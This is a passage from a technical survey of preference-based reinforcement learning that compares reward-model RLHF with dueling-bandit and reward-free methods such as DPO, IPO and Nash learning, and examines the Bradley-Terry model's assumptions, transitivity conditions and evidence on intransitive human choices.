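# Preference-based reinforcement learning without a reward model: dueling-bandit methods and the assumptions they relax

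## Learning from comparisons, with and without a reward model

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead uses a reward function, which gives each action a number, and the program learns to maximise the total. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where it is unclear what function of the robot's sensor readings should serve as the reward. A person who watches two attempts can still tell which one went better. Such a judgement is a *comparison*, also called a "preference label" or, in bandit work, a "duel".

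The best-known use of comparisons is in training chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual method first fits a *reward model*, a function that gives every response a single score, and then trains the chatbot to score well. Other methods learn how to act directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. Several of them descend from the *dueling bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won. Methods without a reward model often still make assumptions about rewards, so it helps to ask separately whether each method estimates a reward function and whether it assumes that one exists.

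### States, actions and trajectories

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the learner takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. In a video game the state is roughly what is on the screen and the action is a move of the joystick. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$. If an episode has $H$ steps and each step earns a reward $r(s_h, a_h)$, the value of a policy is its expected total:

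$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Preference-based reinforcement learning keeps the states, actions and policies of standard reinforcement learning but removes the numerical rewards. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews a formulation in which the learner is told only which of two trajectories was preferred, and each trajectory has some probability of being preferred to the other. People can also compare single actions or states, but to compare two actions well they have to foresee where each one leads. Whole trajectories are easier to judge because their outcomes are visible, but a preference between long trajectories doesn't show which steps were responsible for it.

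A language model fits this description in two ways. The state can be the text so far, with each new token (a word or a piece of one) as an action. Or the state can be the prompt, with the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the second framing for the training environment of InstructGPT, a model trained on human comparisons, and calls it a "bandit environment".

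### Bandits and duels

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with one state and one step. The name comes from slot machines, and the learner repeatedly pulls one of $K$ arms and sees a noisy payoff. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms, $i$ and $j$, and sees only which one wins.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the environment by a table of probabilities $q_{i,j}$ that option $i$ wins a duel against option $j$. Option $i$ beats option $j$ if $q_{i,j} > 1/2$, and the margin is $\Delta_{i,j} = q_{i,j} - 1/2$. The learner estimates each $q_{i,j}$ from the share of duels that $i$ wins against $j$. The number of duels needed to settle a pair grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, so distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about a hundred times as many duels as distinguishing 60% from 50%.

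The options in this table don't need to have scores. The table can even contain a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The best option under numerical payoffs is the one with the highest average, but if we only have comparisons, we need to define "best", and definitions differ. Suppose for now that there is an agreed best option, $i^*$.

The learner may then have either of two goals. One is to keep *regret* low. Regret is the total shortfall of the choices the learner made against the best choice. A common definition for duels charges each round the average shortfall of its two options. If the learner picks $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round $t$, the bill after $T$ rounds is

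$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\Delta_{i^*,a_1} + \Delta_{i^*,b_1}) + \dots + (\Delta_{i^*,a_T} + \Delta_{i^*,b_T})\big]$$

If the best option beats A 70% of the time and B 60% of the time, the regret of a duel between A and B is the average of those margins over 50%, or $(0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15$. A duel of the best option against itself has zero regret but provides no new information. This measure suits a system that serves people while it learns, because users receive every poor option it tries.

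The other goal is *best-option identification*. The learner runs duels until it stops and names a winner, which must be the best option with probability at least $1-\delta$. The designer sets the permitted error probability $\delta$ in advance. Every comparison counts the same, however bad its options are. This suits a laboratory that pays people per judgement and releases nothing until the end.

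A learner can also use a method for identifying a winner to keep regret low. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that a learner that knows it has $T$ rounds can set $\delta = 1/T$, identify a winner and then stay with it. Choosing the wrong winner adds at most about $T$ to the regret and happens with probability at most $1/T$, so on average these mistakes add no more than a constant.

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, extend the identification goal from single options to whole policies, requiring their algorithm to output the optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$. In problems with many steps, the learner has to limit both its *sample complexity*, the number of episodes it runs in the environment, and its *query complexity*, the number of comparisons it asks people to make. In their algorithm, a person compares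 two batches of $M$ trajectories, so each comparison uses $2M$ episodes.

### The usual pipeline

The standard recipe for language models starts with a policy that can already do the task passably, called the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues produced theirs by training GPT-3 on responses written by people. The recipe then has three steps.

For a prompt $x$, the policy generates several responses, and a person says which is better. Here $y_w$ denotes the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time, which was faster because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. The judgements were noisy, and any two of the contractors whose rankings went into training agreed about 73% of the time.

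**Fit a reward model.** This step needs an assumption about where the judgements come from, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability of each choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

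The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are each chosen half the time. A response that leads by one point is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The logistic function is one of several *link functions* that could turn a score difference into a probability.

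The hidden scores are out of reach, so the designer trains a neural network $r_\phi$ to stand in for them. Maximum likelihood means choosing the network's parameters $\phi$ so that the judgements people actually gave come out as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

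where the average runs over the collected comparisons. The loss falls when the winner's score rises above the loser's, and a pair that the network ranks confidently in the wrong order costs a great deal. For video clips Christiano and colleagues used the same formula with the rewards of all the steps in a clip added up.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it doesn't change the best policy in the next step either, so this ambiguity is harmless. Limited data can leave a more harmful ambiguity. Zhang and Ying (2024) point out in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that quite different reward functions may explain the same few judgements,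 and that some of them make it hard to learn a good policy.

**Optimise the policy.** The last step trains the policy to score highly while a penalty holds it near the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses of the kind the reference policy produces. On other responses, a high score may only reflect an error in the reward model, and without the penalty, training would tend to push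 the policy toward such errors. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises the objective.

A reward model reduces the amount of human feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can judge, but a fitted model can score all of it. With such a model, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks they tried.

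Critics make three main complaints about the fitted model:

- It *overfits*, that is, it learns accidents of the particular comparisons it saw.
- It is unreliable *outside its training data*, which is where the policy goes as training proceeds.
- It may be *misspecified*, because people's choices need not follow from hidden scores through a logistic curve at all.

The concern about overfitting has some substance, though ordinary engineering can help. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping the comparisons from each prompt together in training fixed the problem. More or better data can also reduce overfitting and poor extrapolation, because both are errors in an estimate. But more data cannot correct misspecification, which is a false assumption about how people choose. Removing the reward model does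 not correct it either if the replacement method makes the same assumption.

### How dueling bandits reached reinforcement learning

Dueling-bandit research began with search engines. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue and Joachims set out to improve a search engine from its users' behaviour as they searched. Their method did not need a score for the quality of a results page, only pairwise comparisons, which earlier work had shown how to infer from user behaviour. In *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, also from 2009, Yue, Broder and colleagues treated the case of a finite list of options and gave an algorithm whose regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. They also mention applications beyond search, such as the taste of food and the attractiveness of products, which have no natural scale but are easy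 to compare.

Work on learning policies from preferences was under way separately by the early 2010s. According to Zhang and Ying, some methods fitted a reward function first and others searched directly among policies, and for years neither kind came with proofs that it would work. Such proofs arrived around 2020 and drew partly on dueling-bandit methods. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one of these algorithms, PEPS, which uses a dueling-bandit routine to choose actions. To compare two actions in a state, PEPS takes each of them, follows its current policy to the end of the episode and asks a person to compare the resulting trajectories. BSAD, an algorithm by Zhang, Wei and Ying, also compares pairs of actions state by state. Both are designed for problems small enough to list every state and action, which rules out language models. Zhang and Ying's later algorithm, ZPG, removes that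 restriction by comparing whole policies with slightly altered copies of themselves.

In another branch, *contextual* dueling bandits, the situation changes from round to round, as prompts do. Rafailov and colleagues note that theorists here replaced the optimal policy with the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other. This goal makes sense even when preferences are circular and no scores could reproduce them.

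### Estimating a reward and assuming one

A dueling-bandit method can still use a reward model. The method in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) trains a neural network to approximate a reward function, and the paper presents its guarantee as one on the quality of reward models in RLHF.

A method without a reward model may still depend on rewards. BSAD never estimates a reward, but its analysis assumes that every trajectory has an expected reward and that the person picks the batch with the higher average. ZPG uses the share of comparisons a policy wins to estimate how much more valuable it is, which requires a hidden reward and a known link function. Zhang and Ying use the term "general preference models" for models with link functions other than the logistic one. ZPG therefore handles only *utility-based* preferences, which come from hidden scores through some link function. This class is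 much narrower than *general preferences*, which can be any table of choice probabilities.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, is the best-known way to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, but it is slightly awkward to classify. It trains the policy on the comparisons in one step by writing the reward in terms of the policy and putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is therefore fair. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) identify two approximations in the standard pipeline: it replaces pairwise preferences with individual scores, and it relies on a reward model to score responses outside that model's training data. They argue that DPO removes the reliance on the reward model but keeps the scores. This slightly overstates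 the improvement, since DPO's implicit reward also comes from finite data, and they themselves describe DPO as prone to overfitting.

A method that drops the hidden reward altogether needs a different objective. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability of winning a comparison rather than an underlying score. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response that people prefer.

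The table sorts the main families of methods by both questions. One cell is empty because a score fitted without assuming a hidden reward can still summarise which options tend to win, but there is no true reward for it to estimate.

| | Estimates a reward | Has no separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumes a reward exists** | Standard RLHF: fits Bradley-Terry scores, then optimises a policy against them<br>*Neural Dueling Bandits*: learns a reward function from duels | DPO: fits the policy itself by the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the reward implicit<br>BSAD: duels actions at every state<br>ZPG: turns wins into a direction for improving the policy |
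| **Assumes no reward** | No main family | Dueling bandits for general preferences: learn from the table of win probabilities<br>IPO: optimises a function of the win probability<br>Nash learning: looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time |

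## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes, one layer at a time

Methods that assume a reward exists usually assume more than that. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, gives each option a score and also assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A weaker model keeps the scores but drops the logistic function. A still weaker one drops the scores too and assumes only that the options have a consistent order. The most general model is a table of choice probabilities with no assumed pattern.

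One example works for every case. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. How often should they prefer A to C?

| Assumption about choices | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Logistic link (Bradley-Terry) | 0.845 |
| Probit link | 0.853 |
| Linear link | 0.9 |
| Some increasing link of unknown shape | anything above 0.7 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality | 0.7 to 0.9 |
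| One of the three is a Condorcet winner | anything above 0.5 |
| None | anything from 0 to 1 |

The list runs roughly from the strongest assumption to the weakest. The order isn't strict, because none of the three known links includes another. Also, some tables fit an unknown link but violate the triangle inequality, while others satisfy the inequality but fit no such link.

### Links of known shape

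In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at 7 to 3, then A beats C at 49 to 9, which is a probability of 49/58, or 0.845. Equivalently, the logarithms of the odds add up:

$$\log\frac{q_{A,C}}{1-q_{A,C}} = \log\frac{q_{A,B}}{1-q_{A,B}} + \log\frac{q_{B,C}}{1-q_{B,C}}$$

If every choice probability in a table lies strictly between 0 and 1, the table has Bradley-Terry scores if and only if this rule holds for every three options.

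The logistic curve can come from a model of noisy judgement. A person forms an impression of each response, equal to its true score plus a random error, and picks the response with the better impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are logistic. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model this way, as a special case of a model in which the quality of each response is random. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the result is the *probit* link, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. Under this link, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a lead of 0.524 on the normal scale, and twice that lead gives a probability of 0.853.

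There is no obvious reason why people's errors should follow one curve rather than the other, and it is hard to find out which they follow. Even if the learner knew the other two probabilities exactly, it would need about 8,000 comparisons of A with C to tell 0.845 from 0.853 with reasonable confidence. The curves are easier to tell apart for lopsided pairs. In a chain of five options where each beats the next 70% of the time, the last option beats the first 3.3% of the time under the logistic link and 1.8% under the probit.

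The *linear* link makes margins add, so A beats C with probability $0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9$. In the version that Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe, every option has a score $u$ between 0 and 1, and

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1 + u_i - u_j}{2}$$

This form is convenient because an option's average win rate rises linearly with its score, so counting wins is enough to measure the reward. But it can easily produce impossible probabilities. If C beats a fourth option 70% of the time, A would have to beat that option 110% of the time.

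Replacing the logistic link with a probit or linear one swaps one assumption for another of similar strength. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, places the logistic and probit models in one family, whose members all imply strong stochastic transitivity. Meaningfully weakening the assumption requires leaving the shape of the link function unspecified.

### A link of unknown shape

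Suppose the learner knows only that the link rises with the score difference and treats the two options symmetrically. A's lead over C is then twice its lead over B, so A beats C with probability above 0.7, but these assumptions set no upper limit below 1. The probability could be 0.95, for example, if people barely notice small differences in quality but seldom miss large ones.

Picking a single best option does not require knowing the link function, because the option with the highest score is favored in all its duels whatever the link. The link matters when an action has an uncertain result. The action's value is then an average of the scores of its possible results, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

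Take three outcomes, called top, middle and bottom. People prefer middle to bottom 70% of the time, top to middle 60% of the time, and top to bottom 80% of the time. Since only differences matter, and an unknown link can absorb any change of scale, bottom can have score 0 and top score 1. Middle lies closer to top than to bottom, because it beats bottom more often than top beats it. So its score is above 0.5, but the data leave the exact value open:

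- With middle at 0.67, a straight-line link passes through all three probabilities.
- With middle at 0.55, the data also fit, if the link rises to 0.6 at a difference of 0.45, climbs steeply to 0.7 at 0.55 and then flattens out to reach 0.8 at 1.

Now suppose one action always leads to middle, and another leads to top with probability 60% and to bottom with probability 40%. The gamble is worth 0.6, so it is the better action if middle is worth 0.55 and the worse one if middle is worth 0.67. More comparisons of these three outcomes can't settle which action is better, because the example already assumes the probability of each preference is known exactly.

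Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove the general point with a less contrived pair of links. In their example the first outcome beats the second with probability 0.7, the second beats the third with 0.8, and the first beats the third with 0.903. A logistic link fits these numbers, and so does a link made of straight segments. Under the logistic link, a gamble between the first and third outcomes is better than the second outcome for certain only if the first has a chance above 62.1%. Under the segmented link, anything above 60% is enough. At 61% the best action therefore depends on the link, even for a learner who knows every choice probability and exactly how the environment works. (The printed proof has the weights the wrong way round. It gives the first outcome a chance of 39%, at which both links favour the certain outcome. Swapping the weights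 repairs it.)

The lemma shows that the best policy can be impossible to identify, but not that choosing the wrong one loses much. In Wang and colleagues' example, choosing wrongly at 61% loses about 1% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. With top, middle and bottom, the loss is between 5% and 7%, and more unusual links would increase it. A richer set of outcomes would reduce it. If some option beats bottom exactly as often as top beats that option, it must lie halfway between them under any strictly increasing link. Options at the quarter points would narrow the link's possible shapes further. A task with many finely graded outcomes can therefore reveal much of the link's shape, which a task with only three cannot do.

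Knowing the link is not always enough either. In a second lemma, Wang and colleagues consider a judge who always picks the option with the higher score. Given three outcomes, this judge always prefers the first to the other two and the second to the third. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these judgements perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. But an even gamble between the first and third outcomes is worse than the second outcome under the former scores and better under the latter. The judge's choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, because the only evidence comparisons give about how close two options are is how often people pick the lower-scoring one.

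For their positive results, Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the link is known and that its slope is at least some $\alpha > 0$ over the whole range of possible score differences. They turn comparisons into approximate reward labels for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and their bound on the number of comparisons grows as $1/\alpha^2$. The logistic curve meets this condition on any bounded range, but its slope falls from 0.25 where two scores are equal to about 0.0066 where they differ by five points. If the scores can differ by that much, $1/\alpha^2$ is over a thousand times larger than it would be near a tie.

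The link matters even for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt. The highest-scoring response is best under any link, but the usual training objective also penalizes moving away from the reference policy. To weigh an improvement against that penalty, the learner needs the size of the improvement as well as its direction. ZPG requires a known link for the same reason, since it converts win rates into differences in value. A policy-gradient method for unknown links has to get this information from another assumption.

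### An order without scores

*Strong stochastic transitivity* drops the scores. It assumes that the options have some true order, and that if A comes above B and B above C, then A's margin over C is at least as large as either of the other two margins:

$$\Delta_{A,C} \ge \max(\Delta_{A,B},\, \Delta_{B,C})$$

In the running example, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Put another way, a better option does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Every link model has this property because a higher score means a larger lead over every opponent.

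The reverse is false. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort falls in the same order. A buyer always picks the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4.

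No set of scores can produce these numbers, whatever the link. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so the score gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to exceed the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides shows that car 1 would have to lead car 3 by more than car 2 leads car 4. But car 2 beats car 4 every time, and car 1 beats car 3 only seven times in eight. The buyer is sensible but cares about two things, which one score per car cannot express. Shah and colleagues also prove that the mismatch can be large. For any number of options from four upwards, some strongly transitive tables stay a fixed average distance away from every possible link model.

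This flexibility requires little extra data. Shah and colleagues show that, with one comparison of each pair among $n$ options, the best achievable average squared error in the estimated probabilities shrinks roughly as $1/n$, nearly the same rate as for link models. But their best estimator searches through every possible order of the options, which takes too much computation for long lists, and the faster general-purpose methods they study are less accurate in the worst case.

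Dueling-bandit work often adds the *stochastic triangle inequality*, which limits margins from above:

$$\Delta_{A,C} \le \Delta_{A,B} + \Delta_{B,C}$$

Together, the two conditions put A's chance of beating C between 0.7 and 0.9. The logistic, probit and linear links all satisfy the triangle inequality because none of them gets steeper as the score difference grows. An unknown link might get steeper, so it may not satisfy the inequality. If A beats C 95% of the time in the running example, an increasing link can still fit the table, but the triangle inequality fails.

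The two conditions together don't imply a link either. Suppose the first of four ranked options beats the second with probability 0.7, the third with 0.75 and the fourth with 0.85. The second beats the third with 0.7 and the fourth with 0.8, and the third beats the fourth with 0.6. Both conditions hold for every triple, but the argument about the cars also rules out scores for these options.

Transitivity also has weaker versions. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) places the link models within strong transitivity, strong within *moderate*, moderate within *weak*, and weak within the set of all tables. The versions differ when the two known probabilities are unequal. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 90% of the time under strong transitivity, at least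 70% under moderate, and at least 50% under weak. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe *relaxed* transitivity, an adjustable version that divides the lower limit on the margin by a constant $\gamma \ge 1$. With $\gamma = 2$, the running example requires A to beat C only 60% of the time.

Strong transitivity helps much more than moderate or weak transitivity when predicting choice probabilities from sparse data. Shah and colleagues show that under either of the weaker assumptions, the worst-case error in estimating the table is almost as large as with no assumption at all. An algorithm can still use weak transitivity to find the best option, because it only needs to know which option beats which.

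### Two definitions of the best option

A learner that only has to find the best option does not need a full order. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other with probability above one half. Preferences among the remaining options are unrestricted and can even form a cycle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. If these are the only options and a Condorcet winner exists, it must be A, so A beats C more than half the time. If a fourth option beats all three, C may beat A.

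The *Borda winner* is the option with the highest average probability of beating the others. Some option always has the highest average, apart from ties, so a Borda winner exists even in tables without a Condorcet winner. Where both exist they can differ. Suppose A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each, and B beats C with probability 0.95:

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
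| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. A majority prefers A to B, so if a system offers B, most people would swap it for A. But A's victories are narrow, and B does far better against a random opponent. The Borda winner's weakness is that it depends on the other options. Without C, B loses its lopsided victory and A wins by both definitions, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

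Strong transitivity rules out this kind of disagreement. If one option does at least as well as another against every opponent, it also does at least as well on average, and *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that ranking by average wins recovers the underlying order in these models. The table above violates strong transitivity, because A's margin over C is 0.05 while B's is 0.45, but it satisfies moderate transitivity. The choice between Condorcet and Borda therefore starts to matter once strong transitivity fails, even when preferences aren't circular.

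With no assumption left, C may beat A every time, even though A usually beats B and B usually beats C. There may then be no Condorcet winner, but a learner can look instead for the von Neumann winner, a mixture of options that always exists. Estimation is a more basic problem, because a table for 100 options contains 4,950 separate probabilities, while a link model needs only 99 score differences. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that without transitivity such a table gives no basis for predicting a pair that nobody has compared. The best estimate for each pair is the share of its own duels that each side won. Almost every pair of language model responses is new, so a learner needs an assumption that relates pairs to one another.

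A model can share information between pairs without assuming that preferences are transitive. The usual link models give each option one number. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) develops a broader model that in effect allows each option several, so that A can be strong against B for one reason and weak against C for another. This lets the model represent cycles. It gives up a single scale of quality, but it doesn't need 4,950 unrelated numbers to cover every pair among 100 options.

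### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the model is false

A designer can fit Bradley-Terry scores to preferences that no such scores can describe and see no sign of a problem. The training loss falls, the scores settle, and each response gets a number. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain what those numbers mean in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

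They begin with a condition under which the model is true. Suppose that for each prompt, the process that creates the data draws the winning response from one distribution, $p_+$, and independently draws the losing response from another, $p_-$. The preferences in the data then fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

A response scores highly if it appears more often among the winners than among the losers. Independence between winners and losers is sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model to hold but not necessary, since ordinary comparisons can follow the model even when the two are related. Pukdee and colleagues still suggest using independence as a rough diagnostic. For example, if someone makes each winning response by editing the losing one, the two are far from independent, and there is more reason to doubt the model.

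When the model is false, the fit ends up at the Bradley-Terry table closest to the true one. "Closest" has a specific meaning here. If $q$ is the true probability for a pair and $\hat q_r$ is the probability that scores $r$ predict, Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \hat q_r)\big]$$

where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The weighting has large effects. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, equal numbers of each comparison produce three equal scores, as if people were indifferent. If C and A rarely meet, the fit ranks A first and C last. Making a different pair rare produces a different ranking, and people's preferences are the same throughout.

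Even without a cycle, the ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared. The earlier table, in which A is the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner, is again an example. If every pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores reproduce each option's average win rate, so they follow the Borda order and put B first. They predict that B beats A 61% of the time, but A actually beats B 55% of the time. They also predict that B beats C 79% of the time instead of 95%. If comparisons of A with B are more than four times as common as each of the other pairs, the fit puts A first. Someone who reads these scores as a measure of quality would therefore reach opposite conclusions about A and B from two datasets about the same people.

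*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for preferences close to 50–50, where the fit is approximately weighted least squares on the log odds, again with weights set by how often each pair appears. The paper constructs a case in which the fit ranks B above A even though A is better on full deliberation.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) deliberately uses Bradley-Terry scores to summarize a table of pairwise preference probabilities that may not follow the model. Its method first estimates the probability for every pair, then finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log odds, weighting each pair equally. This has the advantage of removing the influence of how often each pair was sampled. The method suits a leaderboard with a few dozen systems, but it is much less practical for responses, where most pairs never occur. The scores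 also cannot represent a cycle of preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues also measured how much error remains as the data grow when the Bradley-Terry model is false. They trained small neural networks on synthetic comparisons, some from a true Bradley-Terry model and some from a version they had distorted so that no scores could fit it. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on comparisons from the true model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points on those from the distorted version. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, as the theorem predicts, because the distortion had left the closest Bradley-Terry table unchanged. The researchers chose the size of the distortion, so the experiment can't show how large the remaining error would be for human judgements.

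In the standard pipeline, the pairs come mostly from responses that the current policy generates. If the Bradley-Terry model is false, the fitted reward therefore depends partly on which responses that policy tends to generate. Changing how the policy samples responses can then change how the fitted scores rank them, even with the same judges and unlimited data.

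## Where the assumptions fail in people, groups and AI judges

These distortions matter more the worse real judgements fit the model. Psychologists have looked hard for people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the evidence is weaker than commonly believed. Disagreement between people is more common, and it can change which response a reward model ranks first even when nobody's preferences are circular.

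### Circular choices in one person

Someone with sensible tastes can have circular preferences. Suppose a person compares flats two at a time by price, size and location, and chooses the one that is better on at least two criteria. If price ranks three flats A, B, C, size ranks them B, C, A, and location ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that preferences based on many criteria lead to circular choices, and that utility theory therefore can't describe many economic choices even approximately.

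In the best-known experiment, Tversky (1969, *Intransitivity of Preferences*) offered Harvard students five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4. Each step along the list cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a slice of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in the chance and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference when two gambles were far apart on the list.

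He screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and five of the violations were statistically significant by Tversky's own test. The table shows the share of times one student chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other numbers.

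| Prize in dollars (chance) | 5.00 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4.00 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 (7/24) | – | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 4.75 (8/24) | 0.25 | – | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 4.50 (9/24) | 0.30 | 0.15 | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 4.25 (10/24) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | – | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 4.00 (11/24) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | – | 0.50 |

The student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time in each of the four pairs of neighbouring gambles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those four results would imply that the 5-dollar gamble beats the 4-dollar one 99.7% of the time, but it won only 15% of the time. Fitting scores to all ten pairs doesn't help much, because every gamble won about half its comparisons overall. The fitted scores are therefore nearly equal, and the model predicts probabilities close to 50% for pairs that the student usually decided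 the same way.

After the experiment, another student described the rule to Tversky quite accurately as taking the higher payoff when the gambles are close and the higher probability when they are far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky was testing whether an experimenter can produce reliable circles, not how common they are. The circles also depended on the gambles used. Of a further 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning. Later work sometimes claims more. *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites May and Tversky for the claim that cyclic preferences are "prevalent in human psychology", but Tversky listed May's experiment among several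 that had found no significant violation of weak transitivity.

### Inconsistency or a change of mind?

A person whose preferences are consistent at every moment may still make choices that look circular in total. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. On any one day she ranks the places consistently, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

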